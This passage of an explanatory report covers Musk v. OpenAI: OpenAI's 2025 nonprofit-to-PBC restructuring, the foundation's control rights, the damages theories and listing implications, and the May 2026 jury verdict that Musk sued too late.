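# What the Musk v. OpenAI verdict means for OpenAI's stock market listing and its remaining legal exposure

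## Background: OpenAI's nonprofit, its company and the October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business. A group of technologists and investors set up the charity, the OpenAI Foundation ("the foundation"), in 2015. The business, OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), builds and sells the AI models and has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. The foundation holds shares in the company and appoints its directors. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI completed a reorganisation ("the restructuring") after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

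Elon Musk, who co-founded the charity and was one of its largest early donors, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its turn towards profit. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and press reports treated the verdict as removing an obstacle to selling the company's shares to the public. How big an obstacle the lawsuit was depends on how OpenAI's nonprofit and its company are connected, and on promises OpenAI made to the two states, which a verdict in a private lawsuit does not affect.

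### The charity of 2015

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's critics have relied on its certificate of incorporation ever since. A copy is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's attorney general. In the certificate, the founders "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to charitable purposes: funding research on AI and developing and distributing the technology for public benefit. No director, officer or other private person may take any of its income or assets. If it ever closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to another charity or to government. It has no capital stock, so nobody can own or sell shares in it.

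Three days later OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public as a research group "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive. The announcement listed funders who had together committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. By 2021 the charity had received only $133 million, according to its tax filings.

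How much of that came from Musk was later disputed. A court order in his case, available on FindLaw, gives a total of about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. This includes quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which he paid until September 2020. Courthouse News, covering the trial, reported that the quarterly payments lasted about a year, which fits the total better than two full years would. The money went first through YC.org, a nonprofit that sponsored OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants.

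Another total for Musk's contributions, $44 million, accompanied his November 2024 request for an order blocking OpenAI's conversion. It covers the same years as the court's total, 2016 to 2020, so later gifts cannot explain the gap. The court's total is backed by an itemised record. Both are far below the $100 million that Musk claimed in a 2023 post on X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* recounts that claim and a commitment by Musk of as much as $1 billion at OpenAI's launch, although the 2015 announcement attributed the $1 billion to all the funders together.

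A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who misuse its assets, so American states leave that job mainly to their attorneys general, their chief legal officers. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) notes that this covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both attorneys general before it could be confident that its reorganisation would stand.

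### A for-profit arm with a ceiling on profits

The charity soon ran short of money for its plans. The founders, including Musk, decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract top researchers and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted control, but Altman testified at the trial that the co-founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has described as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. In early 2018 Musk proposed that he take a majority stake or that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. The others refused, and he left the board that February, citing a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work. Because Musk had once favoured a for-profit arm himself, it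 was awkward for him to argue later that OpenAI had done wrong simply by having one.

OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but OpenAI capped their returns at 100 times the money invested, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also controlled the subsidiary's management, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of profit. The cap was meant to be high enough to attract capital while leaving the public most of the gain if AGI turned out to be enormously valuable.

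Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion through 2022, then announced $10 billion more in January 2023. Fortune (2025) puts the total above $13 billion. In return, Microsoft reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of the subsidiary's profits (The Decoder) and rights to use OpenAI's technology. Those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, so on paper the nonprofit could deny its largest investor access to the most valuable technology the partnership might produce.

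The nonprofit's board used its power over the business most directly in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Investors had no vote. Altman got the job back five days later, after the board's membership changed. The episode can be used to argue either that nonprofit control was real, since the board was able to dismiss him, or that it existed only on paper, since he returned within a week.

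### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a more conventional structure. It would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), remove the caps on profit and end the nonprofit's control of the business.

A PBC is a for-profit company. It has shareholders, it can pay them dividends and it can list on a stock exchange. It differs from an ordinary Delaware corporation in one respect that matters here: its directors must weigh a stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct affects, alongside the financial interests of shareholders. The duty is a loose one. Directors have wide latitude in striking the balance, and only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong. (Confusingly, California law uses the same phrase for a kind of nonprofit.)

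Under the December plan, the PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Former OpenAI employees, lawyers and campaigners who opposed the plan organised as Not For Private Gain. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder, and that the attorneys general, whose authority over the business runs through the nonprofit, would have lost nearly all of that authority.

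Delaware and California were already looking into the conversion. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan came out, and her office retained its own lawyers and an outside financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both officials to stop the plan. It argued mainly that control over how AGI is developed was essential to the charity's purpose, so giving up that control would breach the directors' duty to the public no matter how many shares the nonprofit received in exchange.

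On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave way and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. The Not For Private Gain coalition objected in a follow-up letter that directors of a standard PBC would owe no overriding duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation imposed one, as the existing subsidiary's agreement did. The most important term of the final deal later dealt with this issue.

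SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had made $22.5 billion of funding for OpenAI contingent on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Microsoft also had to agree to new terms, and it reached a provisional agreement with OpenAI in September 2025.

### Who owned what in October 2025

California's attorney general and OpenAI signed a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware's attorney general issued a "Statement of No Objection" and OpenAI announced that it had completed the restructuring. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. This comparison, which draws on Not For Private Gain's statement, shows that the new structure lies between the old one and the December 2024 plan.

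| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Restructuring of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's hold on the business | Controls its management | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can remove them; approval rights over safety and security decisions |
| Duty of those who run the business | Mission ahead of profit | At best, a balance of mission and shareholders' interests | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
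| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity (2023 reporting) and all profits above the caps | A reported $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| AGI, once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not reserved | Not reserved |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's $130 billion stake implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. In its account of the revised partnership, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion and said it would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Any further issue of shares would also reduce every holder's percentage, including the foundation's.

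In addition to its shares, the foundation received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later at a set price. The warrant pays off if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares the foundation gets. Tenfold growth from the October 2025 valuation would value the company at $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant could yield. Without that number and the details of the old profit caps, outsiders cannot tell whether the foundation made a good trade when it gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Not For Private Gain also worried that a payoff that depends on tenfold growth gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

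Microsoft's terms changed too. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. These terms ended the exclusion of AGI from the commercial deal. Not For Private Gain called this change "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

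The foundation planned to use its wealth, mostly shares in the company, for charity. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, OpenAI's term for technical work on reducing AI's risks, but gave no timetable.

### How the foundation controls the company

The foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N common stock, rather than through its 26% stake. While the foundation holds that stock, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its material assets, issue more Class N stock or create most new kinds of share that carry a vote in electing directors. The foundation keeps these powers even if its 26% stake is diluted. It may give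 up the Class N stock, but California's memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's board.

The foundation's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain, which read the company's certificate of incorporation, found that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would have been difficult in October 2025, when the foundation held 26% of the shares. If every share carried one vote and the foundation voted against removal, the owners of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have had to agree. That proportion falls as the foundation's stake shrinks.

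The foundation's authority is strongest on safety. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This was the overriding duty that the coalition had found missing in May, but it covers only safety and security. On pricing, lobbying or the sale of a new product that raises no safety question, the directors balance interests as the directors of any PBC would.

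The Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board, oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum obliged the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee's first chair under the new structure, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. It is harder to determine what counts as a "safety and security" matter, because the committee's authority rests partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published.

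The weak point in this arrangement is that every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board in October 2025. A director who thinks mainly about the company's success in one meeting is unlikely to oversee it strictly in the next. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors put the company first, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is at least a partial counterexample, but an earlier board made that decision, and its reversal does little to support the case for strong control.

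### What the two states can enforce

Both attorneys general took cautious steps to address the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of the restructuring, a second director, in addition to Kolter, had to serve only on the foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

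Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. Among them, the company must give the foundation free access to the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior people must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. It must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. In the California memorandum, OpenAI also committed to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers, a subject on which it has since faced many lawsuits.

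The condition that bears most directly on a future sale or reorganisation requires the foundation to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. The California clause does not require the attorney general's consent, so an attorney general who objected would probably have about three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

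The two states agreed not to object to the restructuring, though this is often described as approval. California's agreement, set out in a memorandum, depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told the attorney general, including its representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. The attorney general also reserved all his rights. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum on its own, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum applies only to its parties and leaves their rights in any other litigation unchanged, so California's decision not to object gave OpenAI no immunity from Musk's claims.

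### What a listing involves

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. In the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The S-1 describes the business, its accounts, who owns and controls it, the risks to investors and any significant lawsuits. Investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood or omission. A company may submit a draft and respond to the regulator's comments confidentially, but it must publish the document before it starts marketing the shares.

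The restructuring made an OpenAI listing far more practical. Before it, investors held capped claims on a business that had to put its mission ahead of returns, and Microsoft had a separate claim on the profits. Afterwards, every owner held what OpenAI calls "traditional stock", which rises and falls with the company's value. Altman said at the time that an IPO was the most likely way forward.

Investors who bought shares in a listing would own part of an unusual company, because a charity would choose its directors. The charity's safety committee could halt a product launch, and on safety questions the directors would have to disregard shareholders' financial interests. These arrangements might not all survive a listing, so Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would. The shares also depended on the restructuring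 staying in place, and by spring 2026 Musk was asking a federal court to undo it.

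## What Musk's lawsuit put at risk before the trial

The threat Musk's lawsuit posed to a listing changed as the case went on. He first sought an order stopping OpenAI's conversion before it happened, and later sought more than $100 billion for himself. He did not ask the court to undo the restructuring until 7 April 2026, about three weeks before the trial. That was his most drastic request and the one he had prepared least.

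### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing OpenAI of breaking a founding agreement to be a nonprofit and of becoming a "de facto" subsidiary of Microsoft. He withdrew the complaint a day before a judge was to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, according to D'Angelo's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman*. On 5 August 2024 he sued again, now in federal court in Oakland, and in November he expanded that case to 26 claims. By then, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis and xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, had joined him as plaintiffs. Microsoft had become a defendant alongside OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

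In late November 2024 Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until trial. It would have barred OpenAI from taking any step towards its conversion or transferring any material assets, so OpenAI could not have restructured, let alone listed its shares. Gonzalez Rogers refused the request on 4 March 2025. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but he had no contract or gift agreement that recorded conditions on his donations. She therefore wrote that it was a "toss-up" whether the donations had created a charitable trust, as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

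The ruling was less of a victory for OpenAI than it looked. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the judge's remark that if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards the plaintiffs. She also offered an early trial on the core claims, because the public had an interest in knowing whether the conversion was lawful. The whole case would probably not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. Bloomberg's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) gives her original date as 16 March 2026; jury selection began on 27 April. The remaining claims, including Musk's antitrust allegations, had to wait for a later phase. An early trial suited OpenAI's hopes of listing, since it might bring a decision before the shares went on sale.

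By May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed three claims that Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf. She ruled that he had no standing, or legal right, to recover money for it. OpenAI then asked her to decide his main remaining claims without a trial. She refused in January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026).

OpenAI had argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest in the money by routing it through donor-advised funds. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed with both arguments, holding that California law lets a donor sue over the terms of a gift and that the funds had sent the money where Musk advised. It was less clear whether the gifts had any terms, since a gift creates a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk maintained that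 he had given on the conditions that OpenAI make its technology open source and stay a nonprofit. The judge left that dispute for trial, along with whether he had sued in time.

Musk had some striking documents to support his case. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". A few months later, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in reply whether OpenAI's big donors knew. Neither remark proves that Musk's gifts came with conditions. In sending the case to trial, the judge found only that a reasonable jury could decide it either way, but that meant OpenAI could lose.

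The same decision narrowed the case against Microsoft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) reports that the judge threw out Musk's claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and his claim of unjust enrichment. She kept the allegation that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI's breach of duty.

Musk dropped his two fraud claims just before trial, with Judge Gonzalez Rogers's agreement on 24 April 2026, leaving three claims. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust (using assets given for a charitable purpose in a way that violates that purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) describes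 the plan for a two-stage trial. An advisory jury, whose findings the judge may adopt or reject, would first consider whether the defendants were liable. The judge would then hear arguments about remedies and decide them herself.

### What Musk asked the court to do

In January 2026, on the judge's instructions, Musk specified the remedy he wanted. He asked for disgorgement, a court order to hand over wrongfully obtained gains, with the nonprofit paying the money to him. The request was awkward because he said he was suing to protect a charity, and on 7 April he abandoned it. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he renounced any remedy for his personal benefit and listed five orders he would seek if he won. Two weeks later, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026), he promised not to seek an award for himself, xAI or any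 fund he controls, and irrevocably committed to the money going to the foundation if the court allowed it.

Musk's notice does not discuss a listing. The right-hand column below is an inference from what each order would have required.

| Order Musk sought | Likely effect on a listing |
|---|---|
| Reverse the restructuring and restore OpenAI as a genuine public charity | No listing in the planned form, because the company's stock dates from the restructuring and a charity has no shares to sell |
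| Hold the foundation and any for-profit subsidiary to the founding commitments, under the court's continuing supervision | The judge could review the listing itself, later share sales and product launches |
| Remove Altman from the foundation's board, and Altman and Brockman as officers of the company | The company would need new leaders before it could market its shares |
| Make Altman and Brockman hand over their equity and other personal gains to the foundation | A change in who owns the company, with little direct cost to it |
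| Make the defendants hand over all other gains from the for-profit business, including Microsoft's, to the foundation | A payment or transfer of shares, possibly very large |

The first order in the table was the most serious, because a company can borrow to pay a judgment, or settle, but it cannot sell shares in a corporation that a court is dismantling. The order was also vague. Musk wanted OpenAI to operate "as the nonprofit it was intended to be", yet elsewhere in the notice he referred to "any for-profit subsidiary or successor", which suggests one might survive. He did not explain what would happen to investors' money. The supervision order receives less attention but could have been nearly as troublesome, because it covered any future "capital raise" that touched on the founding commitments, which could have included an IPO.

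OpenAI's lawyers called all this an ambush. In a response filed on 10 April, OpenAI (2026) said Musk was again trying to recover money for the nonprofit, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. It added that California law lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general sue to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these. He had not tried to block the restructuring when he learned of its terms in September 2025. Musk's own nonprofit expert had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself", only earlier ones. At a hearing on 13 March, Musk's lead trial lawyer had told the judge that he would mention the restructuring, but not in much detail.

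These were strong objections. California's attorney general had brought the cases Musk cited for removing directors, and his main precedents for reversing a completed deal concerned mergers that harmed competition. But California law gives courts broad power to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust, and one of his merger precedents involved a private lawsuit filed four years after the deal closed. The two attorneys general's decisions not to object were also unlikely to hurt Musk much with the jury, because Gonzalez Rogers had granted his request to bar OpenAI's witnesses from testifying about them. She did so partly because California's memorandum disclaims any effect on other cases. A reversal of the restructuring still looked unlikely, but the possibility mattered to a listing because the result would have been so bad.

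### Where $134 billion and $150 billion came from

C. Paul Wazzan, an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, calculated the better-known figure as Musk's damages expert. He multiplied the value of the company by the foundation's share of it, then multiplied the result by the part of the foundation's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50% to 75%. He worked from the $500 billion valuation of autumn 2025, according to Drew, in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*. With a foundation share of 26.2%, the low end comes out like this:

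$500 billion × 26.2% × 50% = $65.5 billion

This matches the bottom of the range in Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which runs from $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion. Three-quarters of the same stake is only about $98 billion, which is below the top of that range, so Wazzan presumably valued the stake at about $146 billion for his upper estimate. He then added $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft's gains, bringing the totals to $78.8 billion and $134.5 billion. News reports give the upper total as $134 billion or $135 billion.

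Other outlets, including Michigan Public (2026), put the maximum at $150 billion. Stocktwits (2026) attributes that figure to a Wall Street Journal report on Musk's change of remedies in April, but his notice contains no sum. It is unclear where the extra $16 billion or so comes from. The $134 billion figure is safer to use because its components are known.

Almost everything in Wazzan's calculation depends on the 50% to 75%. Musk gave about $38 million, and the formula turned this into a claim more than 3,000 times as large. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists the four factors he considered:

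- Musk's share of the donations OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him in a draft ownership table from 2017
- his stake in xAI
- his non-monetary contributions, such as recruiting

Wazzan had no formula for combining them. In OpenAI's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft challenged each step. The 2017 table assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in a new for-profit entity, which he never did. Wazzan counted Musk's holding in xAI but left out his smaller holdings in other companies, including Tesla. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but, when questioned, did not know who Kingma was. He had not worked out what Altman, Brockman or anyone else had contributed, though Musk's share only makes sense in comparison with theirs. The lawyers also accused him of double-counting,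 because he had already estimated the gains attributable to Musk before he added part of Microsoft's stake.

At the hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Wazzan might be taking "numbers out of the air", and when she asked herself whether his analysis was convincing, she answered "Not really", as Capacity (2026) reported. She still let him testify. If she excluded him, she remarked, "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages", according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. In her written order of 25 March, she explained that a judge screening expert evidence asks whether the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, whereas OpenAI's complaint about cherry-picked factors concerned how much weight the testimony deserved. She put off the question of double-counting until after the trial.

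Her decision to admit the evidence was therefore no sign that she would award anything close to $134 billion. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* reported that the jury's view of the amount would probably be advisory too, which would leave the sum to the judge, who had already found the analysis unpersuasive. She also indicated that Musk probably could not seek punitive damages.

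The $134 billion estimate became even weaker in April, when Musk asked for the money to go to OpenAI's foundation. His expert, Wazzan, had testified that all of the OpenAI gains in his calculation belonged to the nonprofit, and that he had analysed no other OpenAI defendant. Up to $109 billion of the total was therefore money the foundation would have owed itself. Only the Microsoft portion had a different payer. The judge might still have ordered Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's for-profit entities to pay, but Wazzan had not estimated how much they owed.

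### How a pending lawsuit weighs on an IPO

Companies often go public while someone is suing them. The lawsuit does, however, affect what they must tell investors and what investors will pay.

The lawsuit appears first in the accounts as a contingent liability, a possible future payment. Under American accounting rules, a company must record a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe the case in the notes to its accounts and either estimate the loss, as a figure or a range, or state that it cannot. OpenAI would probably have had to disclose the case without setting money aside, because the trial was still ahead, the method of calculating the claim was disputed, and the claim ranged from $79 billion to $134 billion.

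OpenAI would also have had to disclose the lawsuit in its S-1 registration statement. After 7 April, to be honest about the risks, it would have had to warn investors that Musk was asking a federal court to reverse the transaction that had created the stock they were being offered.

The most unusual problem was that the lawsuit could put existing investors' ownership in doubt. An S-1 includes a lawyer's opinion that the company is issuing the new shares validly, and buyers assume that existing shareholders' ownership is secure. If a court reversed the exchange of capped interests for ordinary stock, somebody would have to decide what each investor now owned, including anyone who had bought shares since. OpenAI's own lawyers made a similar point when they argued against such an order, telling the judge that a reversal would "unsettle the expectations of numerous parties and counterparties".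 That risk also gave cautious buyers a reason to wait until the case was over.

### An illustrative calculation

OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A money claim of $134 billion is about 16% of that, and one of $150 billion is about 18%.

An investor would discount these figures for the chance that OpenAI would win. Nobody knows what odds investors used, but as an illustration, a one-in-five chance of losing and having to pay the full amount gives an expected cost of $27 billion to $30 billion, or a little over 3% of the company's value. A one-in-ten chance gives less than 2%.

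Microsoft was also a defendant, and as much as $25 billion of the $134 billion related to its gains. Without that part, the claim falls to $109 billion, or 13% of OpenAI's value. The money would have gone to the foundation, which was itself a large shareholder. If OpenAI had paid it $109 billion, every share would have lost about 13% of its value. With its October 2025 stake of 26%, the foundation would have lost about $28 billion on its shares but gained $109 billion in cash. The other shareholders, including anyone who bought in a listing, would have borne the net cost of about $81 billion.

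The comparison also uses figures from two different dates. Wazzan based his $134 billion figure on a valuation of $500 billion, of which it is 27%. A judge who accepted his method and applied it to a newer valuation could have awarded more.

A discount of 3% would not stop a listing. Private investors were still willing to fund OpenAI, which announced on 31 March 2026, four weeks before the trial, that it had raised $122 billion. But Musk was asking only for money at that point. The calculation leaves out the court orders he requested a week later, which are hard to put a dollar value on. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) called the case "an existential threat" because it could change the company's leadership and structure while OpenAI was considering an offering that would value it at close to $1 trillion.

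### Listing plans and doubts unrelated to Musk

Before the trial, OpenAI aimed to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, an analyst's note from the financial data firm PitchBook, judged that date unrealistic and considered mid- to late 2027 more likely. PitchBook published the note on 28 April, the day Musk began testifying, but Rolfes made the argument without mentioning him or his lawsuit.

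Rolfes's main concern was that OpenAI had promised to spend far more than it earned. It had committed more than $1.15 trillion to suppliers of computing power and chips, including Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, while its revenue was roughly $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. From 2027, it would have to pay Oracle alone $60 billion a year, more than its projected net revenue for that year. These payments were fixed even if revenue fell short, and OpenAI had already missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing business customers and programmers to its rival Anthropic. Rolfes argued that public investors would want several more quarters of good results before believing the commitments could ever produce spare cash.

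The note is less convincing about OpenAI's management. On 27 April Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had jointly dismissed as "ridiculous" reports that they disagreed over spending on computing. Rolfes took the denial as a sign that the reports were close to the truth, but by that reasoning no denial could count in a company's favour. The gap between OpenAI's commitments and its revenue is enough to support the case for 2027 without this inference.

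Rolfes thought waiting was risky. PitchBook judged that Anthropic and the data company Databricks were further along in preparing to list, and investors would measure the others against whichever company listed first. Anthropic had higher profit margins than OpenAI and about a twelfth of its infrastructure commitments, so OpenAI would probably look worse in a comparison. Even if OpenAI won in Oakland, it would still have a commercial reason to list quickly and a financial reason to wait.

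## The verdict of 18 May 2026: what it decided and what it left open

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury deliberated for a morning and found that Musk had sued too late. Unless an appeal succeeds, the finding defeats his attempt to reverse the restructuring. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets, although most of the testimony was about that question.

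### Two answers on an eight-question form

The jury of six women and three men heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave them 17 pages of instructions on Thursday 14 May, and they began deliberating at 8:30 the following Monday. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a court official handed her a note at 10:23 and she announced that there was a verdict.

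The judge had already begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury. Musk's damages expert, Wazzan, was an hour into his testimony when the clerk interrupted, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The remedies hearing never resumed, so the judge did not have to return to whether Wazzan's $134 billion estimate involved double-counting.

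The verdict form had eight questions. Three days before the verdict, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that the first ones, on timing, could make the rest unnecessary. Question 1 was whether the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, barred the claim for breach of charitable trust. Question 3 was whether it barred the claim for unjust enrichment. The jurors unanimously answered yes to both. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that the form's instructions then required them to skip all the other questions.

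OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury decided quickly because the evidence was "overwhelming". He may be right, but the verdict form also made a quick decision likely, since jurors who agreed on timing had nothing else to discuss. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that several jurors had expressed unfavourable views of Musk before the court selected them.

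Because the jury was advisory, the decision was legally Gonzalez Rogers's own, and she was free to reject the jury's answers. She accepted them at once, dismissed all three claims from the bench and promised a brief written ruling, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that courts rarely use advisory juries and that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

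### How the deadlines worked

The limitation period in this case started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim, which was not necessarily the day of the alleged wrong. The "should have known" part of the test is stricter, because a plaintiff who ignored clear warning signs can run out of time without realising that he had a case.

Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, explains how that defense applies to the main claim. OpenAI first had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before the cut-off date. Musk could then reply that he had not discovered it, that he knew of no "facts that would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" it, and that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered them.

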